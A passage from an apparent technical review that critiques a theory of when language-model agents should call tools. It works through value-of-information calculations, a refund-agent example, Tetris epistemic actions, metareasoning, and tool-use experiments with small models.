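Language models often don't follow Bayes' rule, though, and extra context can make their answers worse. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that performance dropped when a model called tools on questions it got right in more than 90% of its attempts without them. The 2025 version of the theory partly addresses this problem. It discusses conflicts between a model's memory and an outside source, either of which may be outdated or wrong, and describes settling them as an open challenge.

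### Whether effort is conserved

The next part of the theory concerns "epistemic effort", which Wang and colleagues describe as the informational burden that an agent must resolve to complete a task. Some of it is internal (E_int) and some external (E_ext). The 2025 version gave each combination of task and model a fixed total. The revision instead looks at all the policies that succeed, adds up the effort each one takes, and defines E_min as the infimum of those totals, meaning the largest number that none of them falls below. For every successful policy it follows that

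E_int + E_ext ≥ E_min.

Suppose an agent has three ways to work out how many days a customer has left to return a parcel, and someone has managed to score the effort each takes. The first takes 8 units of internal effort and 1 of external effort, the second takes 3 and 4, and the third takes 2 and 9. The totals are 9, 7 and 11, so E_min is 7. Every method takes at least E_min because E_min is the smallest total, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound holds "by definition".

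They conclude from it that tools "do not remove epistemic difficulty" and only shift where an agent deals with it. That does not follow, because the effort an agent actually uses can vary even though the minimum is fixed, and a lower bound does not determine the rate at which one kind of effort replaces the other. Moving from the first method to the second reduces internal effort by 5 units and adds only 3 units of external effort, while moving from the second to the third reduces internal effort by 1 unit and adds 5 units of external effort.

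The minimum may also be much lower than intended. A policy that answers "eligible" without thinking succeeds with almost no effort whenever the customer is eligible, which would pull E_min toward zero. To exclude it, the definition would have to count only policies that succeed reliably, which again raises the question of how reliable a policy must be.

Then there is the matter of adding the two kinds of effort together. Internal effort might be a number of tokens and external effort a number of calls, and 800 tokens plus two calls isn't a quantity of anything. The paper gives no common unit and insists that effort is not a measure of cost. The paper's web page, however, introduces a cost ratio β, the cost of internal effort divided by the cost of external effort, and redraws the line of least effort as

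β × E_int + E_ext = E_min.

The page describes every point on this line as ideal and leaves the choice among them to preferences about speed, safety and expense. But the theory needs both total effort and total cost to be the same at every point, which is only possible when β = 1. Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort however the agent divides it, and a unit costs 1 when the agent reasons and 2 when it delegates, so β = 0.5. Reasoning all the way has the lowest cost, at 10, compared with 15 for an even split and 20 for delegating everything. If the agent instead moves along the line that the equation describes, every point costs the same, but the task takes 20 units of effort when the agent only reasons and 10 when it only delegates.

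According to the web page, pure delegation can still be "perfectly rational" when internal reasoning would take enough resources, even if the model could do the task alone. This is sensible, but such a call is unnecessary by the paper's own definition, so allowing it contradicts the title. The remaining objection is to agents that delegate out of habit because training rewarded them only for correct answers. This seems to be the better position, though an agent following it has to compare the resources each option would take, not just decide whether the call is necessary.

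### Overthinking and overacting

An agent can do too much or too little reasoning, and too much or too little tool calling, which gives four broad patterns of behavior that both versions describe. The table applies them to the question of how many days a customer has left to return an order if the shop allows 30 days from delivery. A good answer takes one lookup and one subtraction.

| Reasoning | Tool calls | What the agent does |
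|---|---|---|
| Much | Few | Argues at length from typical delivery times that the parcel must have come on Tuesday, and never checks |
| Much | Many | Looks up the delivery date three times, opens a calendar, and reworks the subtraction after each step |
| Little | Many | Looks up the date, then asks a second model to subtract one date from another |
| Little | Few | Looks up the date once and subtracts |

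Overthinking is too much internal reasoning, and overacting is too many external calls. The first row shows the dangerous kind of overthinking, since the agent produces a well-argued answer that may be false. The agent in the second row gets the right answer but wastes effort. In 2025 Wang and colleagues considered the patterns in the first and last rows more promising for building autonomous agents, because both keep external calls to a minimum, but they warned that an agent that reasons very little and makes very few calls may skip a step it needs. An agent that answered without looking up the date would also fall in the last row.

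They attribute these patterns to bad decisions under uncertainty rather than weak reasoning or clumsy tool use. An agent that overestimates its chance of solving a problem unaided keeps reasoning when it should check, and one that underestimates it checks things it already knows. Cheng and colleagues found both errors when they let their four models use tools. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 45% of the arithmetic problems it had solved in all ten attempts without one. Llama-3.2-3B did not call it on 75% of the problems it had sometimes got wrong.

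A poor estimate is only one possible cause. The agent that looks up a date three times may have an accurate estimate but a threshold of 0.999. Or it may have a good estimate and fail to act on it, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did when it skipped its repeat measurements in the block-building experiments. Each problem needs a different fix, and a developer couldn't identify the right one by counting tool calls.

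### Calls that change the world

The examples so far mostly involve looking things up, but many tools do something else. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting software to agents. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyze it; and action tools, which modify something, for example by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. The exact shares are uncertain because Stein estimated use from download counts, which don't show whether an agent called the tool. Still, a theory that covers only gathering information probably leaves out a large part of what agents do.

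The position paper gives two accounts of when a tool call is justified. They conflict once the refund agent has finished its inquiries, is certain that the customer is eligible, and has to issue the refund. According to the abstract, a call is necessary when the agent cannot complete the task by reasoning alone. Reasoning alone cannot issue a refund, so the call meets this condition, as does every other action that a task requires. According to the introduction, a call is justified if and only if reasoning cannot resolve the remaining uncertainty. The refund call does not meet this condition, because no uncertainty remains.

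The threshold rule has a worse problem, because it can recommend an action for the very reason the agent should hold back. Low confidence is a good reason to search the record, but it is also a good reason not to issue a refund. An agent that calls "an external tool" whenever p_t < α, without distinguishing searches from actions, might issue a refund because it is unsure. Wang and colleagues include state changes in their definition of external tools, but they group them with searches and don't separate the two later in the theory.

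Cognitive science offers a distinction between pragmatic and epistemic actions. In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) call an action pragmatic if its main function is to bring the agent physically closer to its goal. An action is epistemic if its main function is to improve the agent's thinking by reducing how much it must remember, how many steps it must work through, or how likely it is to make an error. For the refund agent, searching the record is epistemic and issuing the refund is pragmatic, so the two can require different degrees of certainty.

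Some actions both provide information and change something in the world. Charging one cent to a customer's card, for example, shows whether the card works but also takes a cent. Kirsh and Maglio accept that it is often hard to prove which function an action serves, so they looked for cases with only one plausible explanation. They found them in Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes made of four squares to fill complete rows.

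A piece with four possible orientations starts in a random one, so getting it into place should take 1.5 turns on average, but players used more. Some of the extra turns came while the piece was still entering the screen and partly hidden. Turning it then reveals its full shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner, and players did this more often when the visible part could belong to more than one piece. In about 1% of drops, players first moved the piece to the wall and back, apparently to count columns. They did this mainly before long drops, where the column is easier to misjudge. The piece fell 19 or 20 squares on average after this maneuver, compared with 13 to 16 for drops in general. Moving a piece away from its intended column doesn't help put it there, so it is hard to see what the maneuver was for except checking.

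Another result counts against the idea that agents should act only when they must. Turning a piece 90 degrees on the screen can take as little as 100 milliseconds, whereas a pilot test with three players found that turning it mentally takes roughly 800 to 1,200. The player could manage without turning the piece on the screen, so the action is unnecessary in Wang and colleagues' sense, but it is still the better choice because it saves most of the time. The comparison also measures both options in the same unit, time, while the effort bound has no common unit.

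Tetris players showed more of this habit as they gained skill. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, followed people learning the game and found that the proportion of moves they later reversed went up even as they got faster. By contrast, Wang and colleagues expect stronger agents to do more of the work internally and to depend less on outside interaction.

Tetris is a favorable case for acting, though. A keystroke takes almost no effort and always has the same immediate effect, and the player can reverse a turn or a shift. A web search may take seconds, cost money and return something false. So the Tetris results don't show that language-model agents should call more tools, only that "could the agent have managed without it?" is the wrong test when acting is easy and thinking is slow. The cost ratio on the paper's web page is effectively a concession of this point.

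Kirsh and Maglio point out that the value of such an action can depend on how the agent thinks, which makes it harder to calculate. The value of turning a Tetris piece depends on which mental step the turn makes easier, whereas the value of a price quote to someone buying a camera doesn't depend on how the buyer thinks. Similarly, a tool that sorts a long list may be very useful to a model that loses track of long lists and useless to one that doesn't.

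### Options the interface leaves out

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the idea of epistemic action to language-model agents. Its opening example is a Rubik's Cube. Turning one face changes the puzzle, while rotating the whole cube reveals a hidden side without changing the puzzle. If an interface shows an agent only one face, the agent cannot learn the colors on the others by reasoning for longer.

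They distinguish three ways of improving evidence before a decision. An agent can acquire evidence it lacks by searching, measuring or asking a question. It can transform evidence it already has into a more revealing form. Or it can probe, which means creating a situation to see what happens. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory for testing agents, an agent has to build a circuit with an unknown material to find out whether it conducts electricity, because no document contains the answer.

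The refund agent could use all three. It acquires evidence when it searches the record. If its context already contains forty messages between the customer and the shop, sorting them by date may show that an employee promised a refund before the policy changed. If the shop's rules for gifts are unclear, the agent could run two test orders that differ only in whether the purchase was a gift and compare the results.

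The Theory of Agent distinguishes internal from external tools by where information comes from, which causes a problem for tools that only transform evidence. A program that sorts forty messages runs outside the model, but it only rearranges what the model has already read. Similarly, a calculator's answer follows from the numbers in the question. Wang and colleagues still treat the calculator as external, which suggests that their distinction really depends on where the software runs. That may be a good distinction for a developer, who has to pay for the software and secure it, but it doesn't identify when the model lacks information.

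Liu and colleagues also give a rule for choosing among epistemic actions. The agent should take the action that most improves the expected value of its later decision, after subtracting a penalty for taking it, or decide immediately if no action is worth taking. They point out that the rule is decades old and takes the list of available actions for granted. Even a perfect estimate of each action's value cannot add a missing action to the list. If the refund agent's harness offers only a search function, the agent cannot question the customer, even if it correctly estimates that doing so would be best.

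The Theory of Agent overlooks this gap because Q_world includes every task that is solvable with *appropriate* interaction, whether or not this agent can carry out that interaction. Suppose the deciding fact is in the courier's database and the shop's agent has no access to it. The task is beyond the knowledge boundary and the solvability estimate is correctly low, so under the threshold rule the agent calls its tools, none of which will help. The agent would do better to stop and report what it is missing. If it guesses instead, some of the blame belongs to whoever chose its tools.

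Liu and colleagues propose a benchmark to distinguish a poor agent from a poor interface. It would keep the task, the model and the available pragmatic actions the same while varying which epistemic actions the agent can take. In one condition, the agent would be handed the action it needs. In another, it would have that action among its options but get no hint about when it is useful. An agent that succeeds only in the first condition can use the evidence but doesn't recognize the need for it. They have not built the benchmark, and they know of no existing system that chooses among all three kinds of epistemic action and can justify both acting and stopping.

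## Working out whether a tool call is worth its cost

A tool call is worth making if its result might improve the agent's decision by more than the call costs. Statisticians and engineers worked out how to calculate this in the 1950s and 1960s, mostly for business decisions. Liu and colleagues take their selection rule for language-model agents from the engineer Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). The rule needs only probabilities, payoffs and costs, and the refund case supplies the first two.

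### Putting a price on an observation

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, consider somebody who has to choose an action and can first pay for an experiment. Once the result is in, this person updates their probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Before paying, they have to go through every result the experiment might produce, work out what they would do after each one, and average the payoffs according to how likely each result is. The value of information is the difference between that average and the best they can do without the experiment:

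value of information = Σ P(result) × [best expected utility given that result] − [best expected utility now].

The sum runs over all the possible results. If the person would take the same action whatever the result, the value is zero, however much they would learn.

The experiment is worth running if its value exceeds its cost, with both measured in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer require a unit in which costs and payoffs add up. Money is the obvious choice, but they also describe a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug, who can measure payoffs in patients cured. The director can measure the cost of a longer trial in the same unit, because the trial affects how many of its own participants recover.

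### The refund, step by step

Let p be the probability that the customer is eligible. Granting the refund brings 10 if the customer is eligible and loses 30 otherwise, while refusing loses 10 if the customer is eligible and nothing otherwise. The expected utilities are

- grant: 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30
- refuse: −10p

Granting and refusing have the same expected value when 50p = 30, or p = 0.6, and granting is better when p is higher. At the agent's estimate of 0.7, granting is worth 40 × 0.7 − 30 = −2 and refusing is worth −7. An agent that acts at once should grant the refund and expect to lose 2.

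Now let the agent search the record, which is right 90% of the time. If the record shows that the customer is eligible, the probability of eligibility rises to about 0.95 and the agent grants. If it shows the opposite, the probability falls to 7/34, or about 0.21, and the agent refuses. That leaves four possible cases:

| Customer | Record shows | Probability | Decision | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
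|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | Eligible | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | Grant | +10 | +6.3 |
| Eligible | Not eligible | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | Refuse | −10 | −0.7 |
| Not eligible | Eligible | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | Grant | −30 | −0.9 |
| Not eligible | Not eligible | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.7. Acting at once was worth −2, so the search is worth 4.7 − (−2) = 6.7, and the agent should search if the cost is less than that.

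The second model is right 70% of the time. If it answers "eligible", the probability rises to about 0.84 and the agent grants. If it answers "not eligible", the probability falls to 0.5, which is below 0.6, so the agent refuses. The four cases now have probabilities of 0.49, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.21, and the expected payoff is

0.49 × 10 − 0.21 × 10 − 0.09 × 30 + 0.21 × 0 = 0.1.

The opinion is therefore worth 0.1 − (−2) = 2.1, even though the agent's chance of being right is 0.7 with or without it. Without the opinion, all of the agent's mistakes are wrongful refunds, which cost 30 each, but with it, 70% of the mistakes are wrongful refusals, which cost only 10 each. The solvability estimate counts both kinds of mistake equally, so an agent that used only that estimate would turn the opinion down even if it were free.

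Raiffa and Schlaifer also show how to do the calculation with "opportunity losses", the amount by which each action falls short of the best one for the true state of affairs. A wrongful refund falls short by 30 and a wrongful refusal by 20. An agent about to grant the refund has an expected shortfall of 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is what a perfectly reliable source would save it on average. No tool can be worth more than that, so the agent can reject any tool that costs more than 9 without checking how accurate it is.

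### Why free information shouldn't hurt

If the search took no time or money, an agent following this arithmetic would never have a reason to skip it. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly reflects its evidence. Good answered that a coherent decision maker always expects to do at least as well by making a free observation first. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

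The proof starts from the action that is best without looking. After any result, the agent can still take that action, or it can switch to another that is better given the result. So for each result, the best action does at least as well as the original one. Averaging over the results gives

Σ P(result) × max [expected utility given the result] ≥ max Σ P(result) × [expected utility given the result],

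where each "max" picks the best action. The right-hand side is simply the value of choosing now. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes the right-hand side as the maximum of an average and the left-hand side as the average of the maxima, which can never be smaller. The two sides are equal only if some action is best whatever the result.

If the refund agent searched the record and granted the refund regardless of the result, that would still be worth −2. The gain from searching comes entirely from the cases where the record shows "not eligible". Granting in those cases contributes 0.07 × 10 − 0.27 × 30 = −7.4 to the total, while refusing contributes −0.7, so the difference is the same 6.7.

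### How a free tool can do harm

Good's proof is valid, but its assumptions are stronger than they look. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that "free" rules out every cost, including time and lost opportunities. The proof also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and that looking doesn't affect anything the success of its actions depends on.

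A language model can break the assumption about updating by giving a source too much weight. Suppose the probability of eligibility is 0.8 and the second model offers its opinion for nothing. Granting at once is worth 40 × 0.8 − 30 = 2. An answer of "not eligible" should lower the probability only to 0.63, so the agent should still grant. But an agent that forgets the prior odds treats a 70% accurate source as 70% likely to be right in this case, and refuses. Its expected payoff is then

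0.56 × 10 − 0.24 × 10 − 0.06 × 30 = 1.4.

The free opinion has left the model 0.6 worse off. A developer who saw this in testing could teach the model to weigh the opinion properly or remove the tool.

Schwarz identifies a subtler mistake, which is to treat a search result as if it were the fact itself. When a search returns "no purchase found", the agent learns only that the search found no purchase. There may still have been one, because the database may be incomplete or the agent may have misspelled the customer's name. An agent that updates as if it had learned there was no purchase can end up worse off than one that never searched.

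Ahmed and Salow go further, with a case in which looking is bound to mislead. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance shows its position only to within one place. A person can buy a bet that the number is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before the person looks, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance narrows it to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so "even" now seems to have a 67% chance, and the person buys that bet and loses. Wherever the hand points, a glance leads the person to buy the losing bet.

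One objection is that the person can work out the hand's position, because evidence of "52 to 54" arises only when the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that the person cannot tell exactly which evidence they have, but acknowledge that philosophers dispute this. The case probably matters less for tools that return text, because the exact words stay in the context and the model can reread them. It may matter more for agents that look at images.

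Looking can also change the agent's options. In one of Schwarz's examples, a reader picks between a crime novel and a biography and can first read a summary that names the villain. The summary is free and accurate, but it spoils the novel. For language-model agents, a more common problem is probably limited context space. A long search result fills the context, and if the harness then shortens the history, the agent may lose evidence it needed more. Such a call is not free in Good's sense, even if nobody charges for it.

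Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. Looking is a good idea when it lets you do that. The value of a tool call therefore depends on what the model will do with the result, so developers should calculate that value from the model's observed behavior where they can, instead of assuming that the model will update perfectly.

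### A threshold that depends on the stakes

Under the simple policy in the Theory of Agent, an agent calls a tool when its solvability estimate, here p, is below a fixed threshold α. The value of information gives a different rule. Take a tool that always supplies the right answer at a cost of c, and let L be the loss from a mistake. Without the tool, the agent expects to lose (1 − p) × L. It should call when that is more than c, which is the same as

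p < 1 − c/L.

Suppose the agent is 98% sure, a mistake costs 100 and the call costs 0.5. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2, so the call saves 1.5 on average. An agent with a fixed threshold of 0.95 would not make it, because 0.98 is above 0.95. With the cost of the call held at 0.5, the right threshold moves a long way as mistakes become more serious:

| Loss from a mistake | Call when the estimate is below |
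|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.995 |

A threshold of 0.95 is right only when a mistake costs exactly 20 times as much as the call. It can also make an agent call too often. If a mistake costs 5, a call costs 0.5, and the agent is 93% sure, an agent following the fixed rule spends 0.5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.35. Raiffa and Schlaifer similarly complained that people in statistics regarded the cut-offs of .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe" instead of weighing the consequences.

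Most tools are not perfect. If q is the agent's probability of success after the call, the gain is (q − p) × L and the agent should call when

p < q − c/L.

This covers the opposite failure, in which the agent needs help but the tool cannot give it. Suppose the agent's estimate is 0.5 and the only tool is another model that has read the same messages and can do no better than chance. Then q is also 0.5, and the call wastes c no matter how serious a mistake would be. An agent with a fixed threshold of 0.95 would call this tool, then call it again after every useless reply, because its estimate never rises.

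A tool's accuracy also limits when it is useful. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a source that is right 90% of the time cannot change the decision of an agent that is already 98% sure, so the call that was worth making with a perfect tool is worth nothing with this one. In the refund case, where one mistake is worse than the other, the record can change the decision only if the probability of eligibility is between about 0.14 and 0.93. Outside that range, the agent should not search, even if searching is free, unless it expects to combine the result with other evidence.

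### What defenders of epistemic necessity can reply

Wang and colleagues allow α to vary with risk tolerance and the constraints of a deployment, so a developer could set it to 1 − c/L. One could likewise say that 98% isn't "reliable" when a mistake means a loss of 100, which would make the call necessary. This keeps the slogan true, but "necessary" then means little more than "worth its cost", and the agent still has to do the calculation. It also doesn't help with the useless tool, because no value of α reflects what the tool can do.

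Wang and colleagues raise the more substantial objection that a calculation about one decision leaves out its later effects on the agent. They argue that an agent that keeps delegating tasks it could do itself will not get better at them. To include this effect, let b be the future benefit of attempting a task unaided. The agent should then call a perfect tool only if (1 − p) × L > c + b. In the example with an estimate of 0.98, the call saves 1.5, so b would have to exceed 1.5 to reverse the decision. For a deployed model whose parameters are frozen, b is usually zero, unless the developer trains on what happened. Even then, it seems better to let the model practice where its mistakes don't harm customers.

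Wang and colleagues also complain that agents trained to maximize reward can overuse tools as long as they keep earning it. This is a fair criticism of a reward that counts only correct answers, but if the reward also subtracts the cost of each call, a needless call lowers the score. They say their position fits best where the main concern is developing the agent's intelligence, rather than optimal control or speed. A shop that wants its refunds handled correctly is probably more concerned with control than with developing the agent's intelligence.

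The best defense of using a threshold may be practical. Calculating the value of information requires a payoff for every outcome and an accuracy for every tool, and most developers have neither, whereas a threshold requires only one number. Raiffa and Schlaifer lend this argument some support, since they recommend formal analysis only for the parts of a decision where it is worth the effort. A rough threshold may be good enough for a cheap search with little at stake, but it is a poor choice for an agent that handles both $5 and $5,000 refunds.

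### Thinking has a price too

So far the calculations have assigned a cost to tool calls but not to reasoning. In standard decision theory, a perfectly coherent agent is certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from its evidence, so, oddly, it never learns anything by reasoning. If it sees an invoice with forty prices, it already knows the total. Reasoning adds no new observation, so its value of information is always zero.

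A language model with a whole invoice in its context may be unsure of the total until it works through the addition, and it may still be unsure afterwards. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty, which means not knowing what follows from what one already knows. A theory of when an agent should reason and when it should look something up has to allow for logical uncertainty. Otherwise, it would imply that reasoning is never worth the tokens it uses.

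Assigning probabilities to logical claims is difficult because the usual rules require a probability of 0 or 1 for anything that logic settles. Garrabrant and colleagues proved in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a computer program can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Their program is far too slow for an agent to run, but it shows that sensible probabilities for unfinished reasoning are possible in principle.

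Russell and Wefald dealt with the practical side in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treat a computation as an action whose benefit is that the agent may choose better afterwards:

value of computation = [expected utility of the action chosen after computing] − [expected utility of the action that is best now] − [cost of the time taken].

The value of further thinking has the same form as the value of information, so an agent can compare thinking with searching directly. Suppose the refund agent is only 70% sure because it has skimmed a complicated returns policy, and a careful reading would give the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer is right. The reading is then worth 6.7 before costs, the same as the record search. If it costs 0.2 in tokens and the search costs 1, the agent should read. But if the doubt is about whether a parcel arrived, reading won't help and only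 the search has any value, so the agent has to know where its doubt comes from as well as how large it is.

Liu and colleagues' version of Howard's rule defines the value of evidence relative to a particular agent. Sorting forty messages by date can therefore be worth a tool call, even though an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from it.

Working out whether to think is itself a kind of thinking, so it could lead to a regress. Russell and Wefald avoided this by using quick estimates of a computation's value, for instance by assuming that the agent will act as soon as the computation finishes. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) instead trained models by rewarding reasoning that made the right answer more likely and penalizing its length. Across three models, this cut the number of generated tokens by 20% to 37% compared with two standard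 ways of getting a model to reason, with about the same performance. A model trained this way stops thinking out of learned habit, without an explicit calculation. Following the habit takes little computation, but it may not suit a case where the stakes differ from those in training.

### Looking further than one step ahead

Assuming that the agent will act after the next observation simplifies the arithmetic, but it can give the wrong answer. In the earlier case, the probability of eligibility is 0.8 and the second model is right 70% of the time. That model's opinion alone has zero value, because even an answer of "not eligible" leaves the probability at 0.63, which is too high to change the decision. But suppose the agent can also ask a third model, which is equally accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the second's. If both answer "not eligible", the probability falls to 0.42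 and the agent should refuse.

An agent that plans ahead can ask the second model first and consult the third only if the answer is "not eligible", which happens 38% of the time. The third model's opinion is then worth about 3.9. If each opinion costs 0.5, consulting the third model gains about 3.4, and a 38% chance of that gain is worth about 1.3. Subtracting the 0.5 for the second model's opinion leaves a net gain of about 0.8. An agent that looks only one step ahead never asks the second model, because that opinion costs 0.5 and is worth nothing on its own.

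The reverse also happens. At the original estimate of 0.7, the second model's opinion is worth 2.1 by itself, but it is worth nothing after the record search. If the record shows "eligible", a contrary opinion lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.9. If the record shows "not eligible", a favorable opinion raises it only from 0.21 to 0.38. An agent that added the separate values would value the two sources at 8.8 together, but they are worth 6.7.

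Howard's paper gives an example in which two pieces of information are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. A company is bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost it or how low its rivals will bid. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Learning the cost is worth 1/96, learning the lowest rival bid is worth 27/96, and learning both is worth 29/96.

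The standard way to handle sequences is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes a world with a hidden state, the actions available, how each action changes the state, what the agent observes afterwards, and the rewards and costs. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. The value of a belief is

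V(belief) = the larger of [the best payoff from deciding now] and [the best, over all tools, of −cost + Σ P(result) × V(belief after that result)].

Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the agent computes it by working backwards from the points where it would stop. The value of consulting the second model therefore includes what the agent could gain by then consulting the third. A POMDP can also include actions that change the world, such as issuing a refund, which the threshold rule could not distinguish from lookups.

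The drawback is the amount of computation. With three tools and two possible results from each, there are 6 ways the first step can go, 36 after two steps and more than 60 million after ten. Real tools return pages of text, so no agent can list all the possibilities. In practice a developer has to simplify, for example by having the agent plan only two or three steps ahead or by grouping results into a few types.

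### Whether language models can do the calculation

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested in *Calibrate-Then-Act* whether a language model can make this kind of trade-off when given the necessary probabilities. Their method estimates the probabilities separately, puts them in the prompt along with the penalties for calling tools, and leaves the model to reason about what to do. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in three settings. Each tool call multiplies the final reward by a discount, so with a discount of 0.2 a correct answer after one call earns 0.2 instead of 1.

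The simplest setting is a version of "Pandora's box", a classic search problem. One of three boxes contains a prize, and the model knows how likely each box is to have it. It can guess a box, which ends the game, or pay to check one. Let q be the probability of the likeliest box and γ the discount. Guessing is worth q, and checking that box is worth

γ × [q + (1 − q) × V(remaining boxes)],

where V is the value of playing on as well as possible with the boxes that are left. In one game the probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and the discount was 0.2. Guessing the likeliest box was worth 0.68. Checking it first was worth 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.192, so the model should guess at once. With reasoning switched on, it did this sum correctly. With reasoning switched off, it checked the box with the 4% chance first, then the likeliest one, and then guessed the last.

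Over 100 games, the model matched the best strategy 94% of the time when it reasoned with the probabilities, 23% when it reasoned without them, and 20% when it had them but didn't reason. The 23% is weak evidence of its ability to reason, because nobody could reliably find the best strategy without knowing the probabilities. Comparing the 94% with the 20% is more informative, because the model had the same probabilities in both cases.

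Ding and colleagues also give a shortcut, which is to guess if the most likely box has a probability above the discount and otherwise to check that box. The rule for when to check can fail with three boxes. If all three are equally likely and the discount is 0.4, an agent following the shortcut would check, since 0.33 is less than 0.4. But checking is worth 0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 0.27, which is less than the 0.33 from guessing. Their scoring used the full formula, so this doesn't affect the results.

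The second setting was answering factual questions from PopQA, a collection that includes many obscure facts, with the option of retrieving a document first. The model should retrieve when

discount × (chance of being right after retrieval) ≥ chance of being right without it.

The model's own statements of confidence were badly off, so the researchers fitted a curve that converts each stated confidence into the accuracy that usually goes with it. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029. They then ran 1,000 questions with discounts between 0.1 and 0.65:

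| Method | Retrieved | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 0.578 | 0.213 |
| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 0.501 | 0.283 |
| Reasoning plus estimated probabilities | 65.3% | 0.512 | 0.293 |

The most accurate method was far from the best once the reward included a penalty for retrieval. The estimated probabilities raised the reward only from 0.283 to 0.293, but they led the model to retrieve much more often when the penalty was low than when it was high. The reasoning model without them responded only weakly to the size of the penalty.

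The third setting was closer to programming. The model had to answer a question about a data file without knowing how the file separated its columns, which quotation mark it used, or whether to skip the first row. It could accept a penalty to run a test that revealed one of these, or run its code and see what happened. The file's name gave hints, and a very small neural network was trained on 1,400 examples to estimate the probability of each format from the name. The network's best guesses were right 67% of the time, about as often as the hints allowed.

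For this task, the researchers also trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it practices the task and receives the discounted reward. The model trained without the estimated probabilities earned 0.259 on new files, and the model trained with them earned 0.268. The model trained without them always ran a test before trying any code, even when the penalty for a test was twice that for running the code. The model trained with them tried code first more often when the penalty for running code was low. Its advantage was statistically clear in the two conditions where that penalty was lowest relative to the penalty for testing, and disappeared in the other two, where testing first is usually sensible.

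All three settings vary the penalty for a call but not the harm from a mistake. A wrong answer scores zero and never does damage. Each call takes a fraction of the reward, so doubling the reward also doubles the penalty. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model would search more for a $5,000 refund than for a $5 one if the search cost the same. Qwen3-8B is also much weaker than the best current models, which may need less help with the numbers.

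The method depends heavily on the quality of the probabilities. Ding and colleagues deliberately worsened the file predictions and describe the resulting decline as gradual. The reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251 when they scrambled 40% of the predictions, and it was also 0.251 when they gave every option equal probability. The model earned slightly more, 0.259, after training with no probabilities. When they assigned 95% probability to wrong options, the reward dropped to 0.203.

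## Finding out what the model can answer without help

Ding and colleagues estimated the probabilities themselves and then gave them to the model. A deployed agent needs another source for its solvability estimate, the probability that it will complete the task without a further tool call. Developers can try to get this estimate from the model by asking how sure it is, having it answer the same question many times, or reading the numbers it computes internally. All three methods seem to assume that the model has some degree of confidence to measure, which is not obvious.

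### What would count as a belief

Researchers can find out how confident people are by offering them bets or by paying them according to the accuracy of their forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that neither method works on a language model, which cannot collect the money and may not want it. But researchers can read and change every number the model computes, so Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking inside the model for a signal that marks claims as true or false, or as more or less certain, and that helps determine what the model writes.

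They propose four standards for such a signal: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Suppose researchers find a signal in the refund agent that seems to record whether a customer is eligible. It is accurate if it is right in most cases where the model ought to know the answer. It is coherent if a reading of 0.7 for "this customer is eligible" goes with a reading of about 0.3 for "this customer is not eligible", and if rewording the sentence makes no difference. It is uniform if researchers can read it in the same way for shoes and televisions. The agent uses it if changing the signal can change the agent's decision. A signal can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

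Accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested other researchers' probes, which had been trained to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. The probes did well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". But when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlates with truth in simple sentences, rather than truth itself.

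Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model trained to predict text may still have beliefs. They say that critics who deny this because the model only predicts text confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and people still ended up tracking the truth about many things. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any current model meets their standards for belief.

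### Asking, repeating the question and reading probabilities
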